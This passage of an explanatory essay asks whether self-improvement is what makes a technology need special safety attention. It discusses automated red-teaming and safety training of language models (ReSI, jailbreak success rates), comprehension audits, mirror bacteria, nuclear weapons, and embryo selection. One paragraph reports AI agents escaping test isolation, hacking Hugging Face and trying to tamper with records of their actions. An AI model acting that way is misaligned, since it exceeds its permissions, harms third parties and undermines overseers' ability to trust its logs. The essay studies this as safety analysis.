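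A more direct reply is that self-improving methods can find and repair faults as well as pass them on. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune gives this as one of three reasons for working in the field. The others are that the benefits could be enormous, including cures for diseases, and that someone will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. Clune co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI.

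Only one of the three reasons, the one about repair, addresses whether faults accumulate. The benefits might justify taking the risk, but they don't reduce it. Inevitability could be a reason to work on safety, but not a reason to think that the work will succeed.

Clune's examples of repair include Rainbow Teaming, a method that automatically generates many different kinds of attack on a model. Such methods can reveal surprising weaknesses and help developers patch them. If they improve as AI does, the chance of repair could rise along with the difficulty of the problem. But a search for failures can't prove that none remain. Clune has also co-written articles warning that open-ended algorithms are creative and can surprise their users.

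Zheng and colleagues cite automated researchers that have already developed training methods to reduce alignment failures one at a time. People already knew what was wrong in those cases, which might not be true of a subtle change in a model's goals.

Their own system, ReSI, goes further by automating repeated rounds of safety improvement. Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated methods attack the current model, and ReSI keeps the attacks that get harmful answers.
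2. ReSI tries combinations of those attacks and different training methods in short, cheap runs, then picks the most promising.
3. It trains full versions, adjusts them in response to test results, and uses a "Pareto gate" to decide whether one may replace the current model.

To pass the gate, a new model must resist attacks better than the current one. It must also stay within a small margin of the *original* model at following instructions and answering harmless requests. ReSI's rule therefore limits the total measured loss to that margin, however many rounds there are. If each round could instead lose 1% relative to the round before, 50 rounds could lose about 40%.

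Zheng and colleagues tried ReSI on four models. The table shows how often two kinds of attack absent from the models' training succeeded. X-Teaming uses several AI agents that adapt their approach over a conversation, and H-CoT hijacks a model's reasoning about safety.

| Model | Rounds accepted | X-Teaming, before and after | H-CoT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 72% → 4% |
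| Ministral | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 98% → 18% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 100% → 0% |
| Safin | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 82% → 6% |

The average success rate for X-Teaming fell from 86% to 31%. Among the four leading models that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison, the lowest rate was 57%, for GPT-5.6-Luna. The drawbacks included a drop in Ministral's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, from 71% to 66%, and both Ministral and Safin became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

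These are large gains, and they show that repair can generalise beyond the faults it started from. But every run stopped after one to three accepted rounds, when no new candidate could pass the gate, so we can't infer what would happen over 50 redesigns. The tests also measured whether people could trick a model into giving harmful answers, not whether its goals were sound.

ReSI is also "recursive" only in what its developers call a bounded sense. The search procedure and the gate stay the same in every round, and an older model, GPT-4o, guides the research throughout. Making the model safer therefore does not make it better at producing the next improvement, so the process falls short of recursive self-improvement.

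This limitation also makes ReSI more reassuring, because the model it improves cannot influence the standard it has to meet. Zheng and colleagues point to recent surveys that distinguish self-improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator from the open-ended kind, which can also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Inherited faults are much more worrying in the open-ended kind, since a fault could weaken the test that would have caught it. But a fixed test can miss new kinds of fault, so people have to update it, and to do that well they need to understand what they are testing.

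### Examining the people

Premise 4 doesn't require AI to produce work too difficult for experts. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI's work could overwhelm people long before it becomes that difficult. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with traceable AI use and 46% for other code. These figures are consistent with people paying less attention to each line, but fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, and people still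 reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use.

Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, and on average they were not significantly more efficient. AI could also help people understand code by explaining it, but someone would still have to know enough to tell whether the explanation was right.

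Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly with "comprehension audits". Independent auditors, ideally from outside the company, would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral defence of a thesis.

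The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices, and have a good grasp of the results. The auditors would try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, so studying hard the night before the audit should not be enough.

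If a team failed, the company would have to pause any release, internal or external, that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and the company would have to roll back earlier releases. Individuals would not face discipline, because the aim is to find gaps in understanding, and people hide gaps if they expect punishment.

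Auditors could examine a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would need other clues about where to look. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but much less likely to find a single badly understood change that introduces a serious fault.

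No company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the grading standards need work. Companies could also weaken the audits under competitive pressure, which is one reason governments might make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither agreement includes testing what staff understand.

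A more basic limit is that the audits don't require anyone to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour. This is reasonable, since nobody in the industry can yet do so fully, and a test that everyone failed would be no use. But a flaw in a model's aims would be in the workings that the audits don't require anyone to explain. An audit could confirm that people understand how they trained and tested a model, and still not show whether the model has inherited a fault that the tests missed.

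## Dangerous technologies that do not redesign themselves

Self-improvement may be a good reason to worry about a technology without being the only one. The necessity claim reserves special safety attention for technologies capable of recursive self-improvement, so one clear counterexample would refute it. People have called for special precautions against several technologies that don't redesign themselves. Whether any of these is a counterexample depends on what people feared and whether their reasons were good.

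### Nanotechnology and the rival criterion

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He warned that if such machines could copy themselves using materials found in nature, tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*). This scenario became known as the grey goo problem.

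The machines in this scenario are dangerous because their number keeps doubling, even though they never improve. If each machine weighed a trillionth of a gram and their number doubled every hour, a single machine would become a population weighing about as much as the dry matter in all life on Earth after 100 hours. Real machines would run short of energy and materials long before then, but the calculation shows why Drexler spoke of days.

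Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, turned this worry into a general criterion in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can replicate: "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many". He also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

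Self-replication is an alternative to recursive self-improvement as the property that singles out a technology for special safety attention. It clearly matters for safety because the damage no longer depends on how much someone releases. Even a tonne of poison can kill only a limited number of people, but a gram of a replicating agent might have no such limit.

Self-replication is far too broad a criterion, since wheat, yeast and rabbits all replicate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites the Heifer Project, a charity that gives livestock to poor families, as an example of a safe self-replicating "technology". Joy himself wrote that uncontrolled replication on computer networks was mostly a nuisance. Replication is a special danger only if the copies do serious harm, can survive without human help, and have little to keep their numbers down.

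Engineers can work on each of these conditions. Freitas and Merkle describe one design in which the machines depend on instructions broadcast from outside, and another in which they need a "vitamin", a component they can't make themselves. Either design would make it almost impossible for the machines to replicate outside a highly artificial setting.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that useful nanotechnology doesn't need self-replicating machines, just as a car factory doesn't need cars that can build cars. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that don't replicate would be simpler and more efficient. He complained that the fear of grey goo had diverted attention from more serious issues, including strategic competition. On this view, people could do great harm with nanotechnology that neither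 replicates nor improves itself, for example by using it to make weapons.

Nanotechnology is a weak counterexample to the claim that a technology needs special safety attention only if it can recursively improve itself, because nobody has built the nanomachines considered dangerous and the precautions have mostly been voluntary guidelines. Scientists took much stronger precautions with engineered microbes.

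### Engineered microbes

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut and join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria, which would copy it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

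The eleven scientists who signed the letter worried mainly that new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. This seemed possible because researchers did the work in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the moratorium would delay worthwhile research.

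The moratorium created a problem, because it is hard to find out whether an experiment is dangerous without doing it. *Trust in Science*, which compares the Asilomar conference with later debates about gene editing, quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could establish the facts "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment offered a way to do the experiments at lower risk. In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 from the news media, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable containment, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

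*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, an overview of the regulations, sets out two principles that the conference adopted. Scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as a secure laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants began designing safer strains in their free time at the conference.

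Later rules have focused on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox much more lethal, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for research expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, defined as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death.

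The scientists at Asilomar and the officials who wrote the later rules worried about how far an organism could spread and how much harm it would do, and neither group relied on self-improvement.

### Whether evolution counts as self-improvement

Someone defending the necessity claim could reply that microbes improve themselves. Without anyone redesigning them, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and viruses adapt to new hosts. If this is recursive self-improvement, engineered microbes meet the criterion and are not a counterexample to the claim.

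Evolution meets the first half of the definition reasonably well. If the "self" can be a whole line of descendants, as Genewein and colleagues allow for AI, then a population of bacteria can improve its own design. But the second half requires each improved version to be better at making the next improvement, and that usually doesn't happen. Natural selection, like a genetic algorithm, improves its products while its method stays the same. A bacterium that has become resistant to penicillin, for example, is no better at producing useful mutations.

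Some evolving bacteria are an exception. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks to watch them evolve. About half eventually evolved much higher mutation rates, which changed how they searched for improvements. But most mutations are useless or harmful, and although the bacteria kept getting better at competing in their flasks for tens of thousands of generations, the gains came more and more slowly. Evolution is fully automated, and a bacterial generation can take less than an hour, but evolution only occasionally changes the process that produces the improvements.

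Even if evolution counted as self-improvement, self-improvement wouldn't be necessary for a technology to warrant special safety attention, because a pathogen can be catastrophic without evolving much. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, yet the virus changed so little that the same basic approach to vaccination worked from 1796 until eradication.

Evolution still matters for safety, because a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory today may have descendants that can. So part of the argument about inherited faults applies to anything that replicates with variation, even if it never gets better at improving.

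### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each of these molecules. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to change all these molecules at once. Scientists might eventually be able to build one.

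In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Their group included people who had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. The argument in Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A mirror bacterium could find food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are available in many natural environments and inside possible hosts.
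2. Immune systems might barely respond to it, because they recognise invaders partly by the handedness of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use for recognition, and didn't reliably trigger antibodies.
3. The viruses that normally infect bacteria couldn't infect it. Many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it.
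4. It could therefore persist and spread in the environment, repeatedly infecting people, animals and plants.

Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so each step of the argument relies on inference from ordinary bacteria and isolated mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues accept that their analysis is uncertain and say only that they can't rule out the worst case, in which lethal infections become widespread in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They also think a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

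None of these steps requires the bacterium to improve. In isolation, it would be exactly as robust as the ordinary strain its makers based it on. It would be dangerous because the living things around it evolved their defences against organisms of the opposite handedness.

Adamala and colleagues considered biological containment, which scientists adopted at Asilomar, but rejected it as a solution for mirror bacteria. One form of it makes bacteria depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature. Suppose (with invented figures) that one cell in 100 million mutates to live without the substance. A one-litre flask of dense culture can contain a trillion cells, so about 10,000 of them could escape containment. If the bacteria needed two such substances and the mutations were independent, only about one flask in 10,000 would contain a cell that could do without both. This is a big improvement,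 but scientists might grow many flasks. Someone could also remove the safeguards on purpose, which Adamala and colleagues think would be comparatively easy once the first mirror bacterium existed.

Defences such as mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places from mirror bacteria. But nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop the bacteria from spreading and diversifying. Evolution would make the problem worse, although the bacteria would be dangerous even before they evolved.

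The benefits also seem small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA.

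The 38 scientists would put no new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. Two of them explain in an article for Think Global Health that individual molecules "cannot replicate in the environment or evolve to become more dangerous". This is close to Joy's criterion, with evolution added, and here it usefully separates research that should continue from research that should stop.

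Scientists have largely accepted the warning. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The article in Think Global Health says that, as far as its authors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. It also describes plans for conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and an independent study by the US National Academies.

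Turning this agreement into rules is harder. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving more difficult than people might expect. Part of the difficulty is that much of the underlying chemistry is useful in medicine. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which could help with monitoring but would not contain an outbreak.

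Mirror bacteria are a difficult case for the claim that only recursively self-improving technologies need special safety attention. They could cause enormous and possibly irreversible harm, and ordinary precautions would fail because people can't learn from a first accident if they can't contain it. A determined defender of the claim could still object that mirror bacteria are hypothetical, but that objection doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which already exist.

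### Nuclear weapons

An atomic bomb contains a feedback loop. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each split causes two more, about 80 doublings can split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. But the later neutrons are no better at splitting nuclei than the first one. The explosion stops the reaction by blowing the fuel apart, and it leaves nothing that could build another bomb.

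The superpowers were also in a larger feedback loop, because each one's arsenal gave the other a reason to expand its own. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the total reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bombs became more powerful during the arms race, but their greater power did not make anyone better at designing them. People designed them, with growing help from computers.

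Nuclear weapons research helped to develop the computers that later made AI possible. One of the first problems that scientists ran on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It would be absurd to guard warheads because of this contribution to a self-improving process, although a very strict supporter of the proportionality claim might count it.

Governments tried to control nuclear weapons almost immediately. In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, proposed that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The US then presented a version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, which never adopted it. Later treaties and efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons were more successful, and only nine states have them today.

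Nuclear weapons have also been easier to control because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Governments can therefore concentrate on controlling those materials. Bostrom considers this lucky, because control would have been close to impossible if people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

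Nuclear weapons refute the claim that a technology needs special safety attention only if it can recursively improve itself, because they can't do so and still need more precautions than most new products. They also show that Joy's criterion of self-replication is missing something important, since a technology that doesn't replicate can still destroy civilisation if people build enough of it.

### AI that never improves itself

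AI is less of a logical problem for the necessity claim, because AI as a whole may be capable of recursive self-improvement and so qualifies for special attention anyway. But many individual AI systems aren't capable of it. A program that designs proteins, for instance, might help someone make a toxin while being useless for AI research. If that program deserves special precautions, the reason has to be what it can do in biology.

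The dangers of general AI systems also often don't depend on self-improvement. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find thousands of serious software vulnerabilities would be just as useful to criminals if the model could never help build a better model. Nielsen writes that the basic issue with superintelligent AI is how much power a system gives to its user or to itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

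AI systems can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

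The agents didn't have to redesign themselves to do any of this. They needed hacking skill, a way out of their test environment, and a way to work together. AI had probably helped write the software behind them, since OpenAI uses AI in practically every part of its work. But the same agents could have done the same damage if people had written every line. Better isolation and monitoring would be sensible in either case.

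Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate a danger of automating AI research. Agents that get round their restrictions during a test might also do so while building their successors. Self-improvement would then worsen a problem that would be serious for companies even without it.

### Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom asks how a discovery could devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

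Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

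| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction is so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real thing |
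| 0 | The technology has a hidden risk, so that people who use it in good faith cause a disaster | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If ten million people could make a nuclear bomb at home and one in 100,000 of them used it, there would be 100 attacks, perhaps each on a different city. If a single release of an agent could kill billions, one willing group would be enough, so the weapon could be much harder to make and still leave civilisation vulnerable.

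Type 0 is more realistic than its example suggests. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Further calculations correctly indicated that it wouldn't. But a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

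Bostrom doesn't define any of these types by self-improvement. His household bomb would never improve or copy itself. Self-improving AI could still lead to several of the types. If companies or states kept developing it despite the danger because they feared their rivals would, that would be Type 2a. If everyone wrongly agreed that it was safe, that would be Type 0. The AI might also discover a weapon that anyone could make, which would create a Type 1 vulnerability.

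Bostrom's examples are enough to show that self-improvement is only one way for a technology to become catastrophic. Most of them are deliberately unreal, and he leaves open whether any technology of the kinds he classifies is waiting to be found. The remaining view, the proportionality claim, allows other technologies to deserve special attention but ties the amount to their connection with self-improvement.

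### The case for treating other dangers as derivative

The best defence of the proportionality claim starts from the fact that many of these dangers don't exist yet. Mirror bacteria, molecular machines and household bombs would all require discoveries that people may not make for decades, if ever. Self-improving AI could make them much sooner:

1. The most dangerous technologies still to come depend on research that nobody has done.
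2. Self-improving AI could do that research far faster than people can.
3. So most of the near-term risk from those technologies comes through self-improving AI.
4. So they deserve attention mainly to the extent that they are connected with it.

Nielsen comes close to accepting this. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that an ordinary small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that superintelligent AI would greatly speed up their discovery. Without the prospect of such AI, though, he would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have so far coped surprisingly well with the dangers they invent.

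Chan and colleagues support the second step, arguing that an intelligence explosion could lead to earlier biological and cyber attacks. They also list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies it might deliver early. They count that as a benefit, but it could also revive the concerns about nanotechnology.

Mirror bacteria show how much faster research could matter. Scientists writing in Think Global Health thought in 2025 that people could build them within 10 to 30 years. If AI made all the necessary research ten times faster, the range would shrink to one to three years. Laboratory work would probably not speed up that much, but even a threefold acceleration would put the earliest date just over three years away. Negotiating an international ban might take longer than that.

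### Dangers that people can create today

The defence is much weaker for technologies that already exist. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a war between two of them would require no new discovery. Researchers have already made viruses more lethal. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons long before AI could help them.

We can make the comparison clearer by asking how much of each risk would disappear if self-improving AI never arrived. The figures in this table are invented and represent the chance of a catastrophe over the next 20 years.

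| Danger | Without self-improving AI | With self-improving AI | Share of the risk due to self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| Release of mirror bacteria | 0.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Runaway nanotechnology | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

On these figures, the risk from nanotechnology is almost entirely derivative and the risk from nuclear war is mostly not. A supporter of the proportionality claim could treat nuclear war as an exception, but the other rows are also a problem for the claim, because the non-derivative risk can be large even when it is a small share of the total. If mirror bacteria would kill a billion people, a 0.5% chance of releasing them amounts to five million expected deaths, which would justify special precautions even if self-improving AI were impossible.

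How much of the risk we attribute to self-improving AI also depends on the period we choose. If people would eventually learn to make mirror bacteria without it, self-improving AI accounts for most of the risk over 20 years but perhaps little of it over a century. It would mainly reduce the time we have to prepare. This is a good reason to treat the problem as more urgent, but not to think that it exists only because of AI.

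Another weakness of the fourth step is that the source of a risk may not be the best place to reduce it. Even if self-improving AI accounted for 90% of the danger from mirror bacteria, monitoring the sale of a few unusual chemicals might be cheaper and more reliable than controlling AI research, and it would hinder people trying to make the bacteria with or without an AI's help. For ordinary biology, Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. These precautions require detailed attention to biology, including from people who know nothing about AI.

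Controls on self-improving AI would cover dangers that nobody has thought of. No one can monitor the ingredients of an unknown weapon, but a government might be able to slow the research that would discover it. This is the most valuable part of the derivative argument, and it is a reason to give self-improving AI more attention than the known dangers alone would justify.

But even this advantage, like the argument from speed, depends on how fast AI can do research, not on whether it improves itself. If the worry is about technologies that lead to other dangerous technologies, it applies to anything that speeds up discovery. AI may do this to an unusual degree, but so might anything else that greatly increased the supply of good researchers, including enhancing human intelligence.

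## Enhanced humans and brain emulations

The proportionality claim is that a technology deserves special safety attention roughly in proportion to the strength of its self-improvement loop. Nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria are awkward cases for this claim because they don't redesign themselves. Human enhancement is a better test, since more intelligent people might find better ways to make people more intelligent, and people copied into software might improve that software.

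### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Someone builds a superhumanly intelligent computer.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
- People connect to computers so closely that we could reasonably call them superhuman.
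- Biologists improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the new minds to then create still more intelligent ones, in even less time.

This is Good's loop, but most of the routes involve enhancing people. Good's argument doesn't obviously require a machine. In the comments on *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader replaced "machine" with "person" throughout the argument. Improving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and so on. Another commenter objected that nobody, however intelligent, has time to become an expert in every field. That is a problem for Good's definition, which requires superiority at everything, but a group of enhanced people could divide up the work.

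Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems. AI has since advanced much faster than any method of enhancing people.

Enhancement would still remove the obstacle that Yudkowsky emphasised in his debate with Hanson, because it would change the brain itself.

### Choosing among embryos

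In embryo selection, a fertility clinic fertilises several eggs and reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. It calculates a polygenic score for each one, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents can use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise a child's IQ:

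| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | less than 130 |

The first four figures follow from Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, described in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), that the genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so testing ten times as many embryos adds only about 7 points.

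These estimates also assume that clinics can measure all the relevant common variants perfectly, but real scores are much less accurate. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated a gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016. For actual patients, who often have fewer embryos and lose some to failed implantation or miscarriage, it estimated a gain of less than 1 point.

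Polygenic scores have improved since then. *How to Make Superbabies*, which is enthusiastic about the technology, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is much more sceptical, but its assumptions also give about 6 points. Both figures are roughly half of Shulman and Bostrom's.

A score can also look more accurate than it is. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, the score may pick out families or ethnic groups that did well for social reasons, which doesn't help in choosing between siblings. Companies therefore need to test whether their scores predict differences between siblings.

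Parents can already buy this service. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that companies offer selection for embryos "deemed 'healthy' and/or 'intelligent'" and expects its use to grow, despite substantial uncertainty about whether it works as parents hope. An April 2026 guide for prospective parents, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a podcast, compares the screening companies and discusses which clinics offer it. However, most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*

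### Several generations in the laboratory

The last two rows of Shulman and Bostrom's table would take more than a century if each generation had to grow up. Shulman suggested a faster method in 2009, called iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
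4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant the final embryos.

Ten rounds of embryo selection would take about five years. Repeated selection works much better than choosing once from a larger batch, because each round combines the best genetic variants from different embryos, creating new combinations to select from in the next. But a gain of 130 IQ points would put a person far outside the range of existing IQ tests, so it is unclear what that person could do.

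Scientists can't yet do this with human cells. The main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells, as the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains. A 2023 review, *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived In Vitro Gametogenesis and Synthetic Embryos*, describes major biological problems then unsolved. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, however, treats several powerful methods, including a form of iterated selection, as plausibly feasible within two decades. Even then, the children might be only distantly related to their legal parents, which could put many people off.

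The laboratory rounds of iterated embryo selection aren't recursive self-improvement, because the embryos get better scores while the method of choosing them stays the same, as in a genetic algorithm. The process becomes recursive only when the children grow up and some of them improve the method. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could enable very large changes.

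### Connecting brains to computers

Implants already help some people with Parkinson's disease, and let some paralysed people communicate or control a robot arm. Making a healthy person more intelligent is much harder. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that brain–computer interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, our eyes and hands already move information in and out of the brain well, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. People also can't download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

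Connecting the implant to a very capable AI would change this, but then the AI would be doing most of the thinking. Improving the AI would matter more than improving the implant, so the implant would mostly be part of the AI's self-improvement loop.

### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would copy the structure of a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to do the same mental work. It would have three stages:

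1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The original brain doesn't survive.
2. Modelling. Software traces the neurons and their connections through the images. Researchers also need to work out how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how it changes with learning.
3. Running. A computer simulates the resulting network and connects it to a real or simulated body.

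The second stage is harder than it sounds. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in the 1980s, but the map alone was not enough to build a working model of the worm's brain. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Researchers used it to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, but the simulated neurons couldn't learn. In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

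If someone did emulate a human brain, the self-improvement loop could become very short. A company that scanned a neuroscientist with 30 years of experience could copy the file and have a second expert the same day. Given enough computers, a hundred copies running at ten times human speed could do 1,000 years of thinking in a year.

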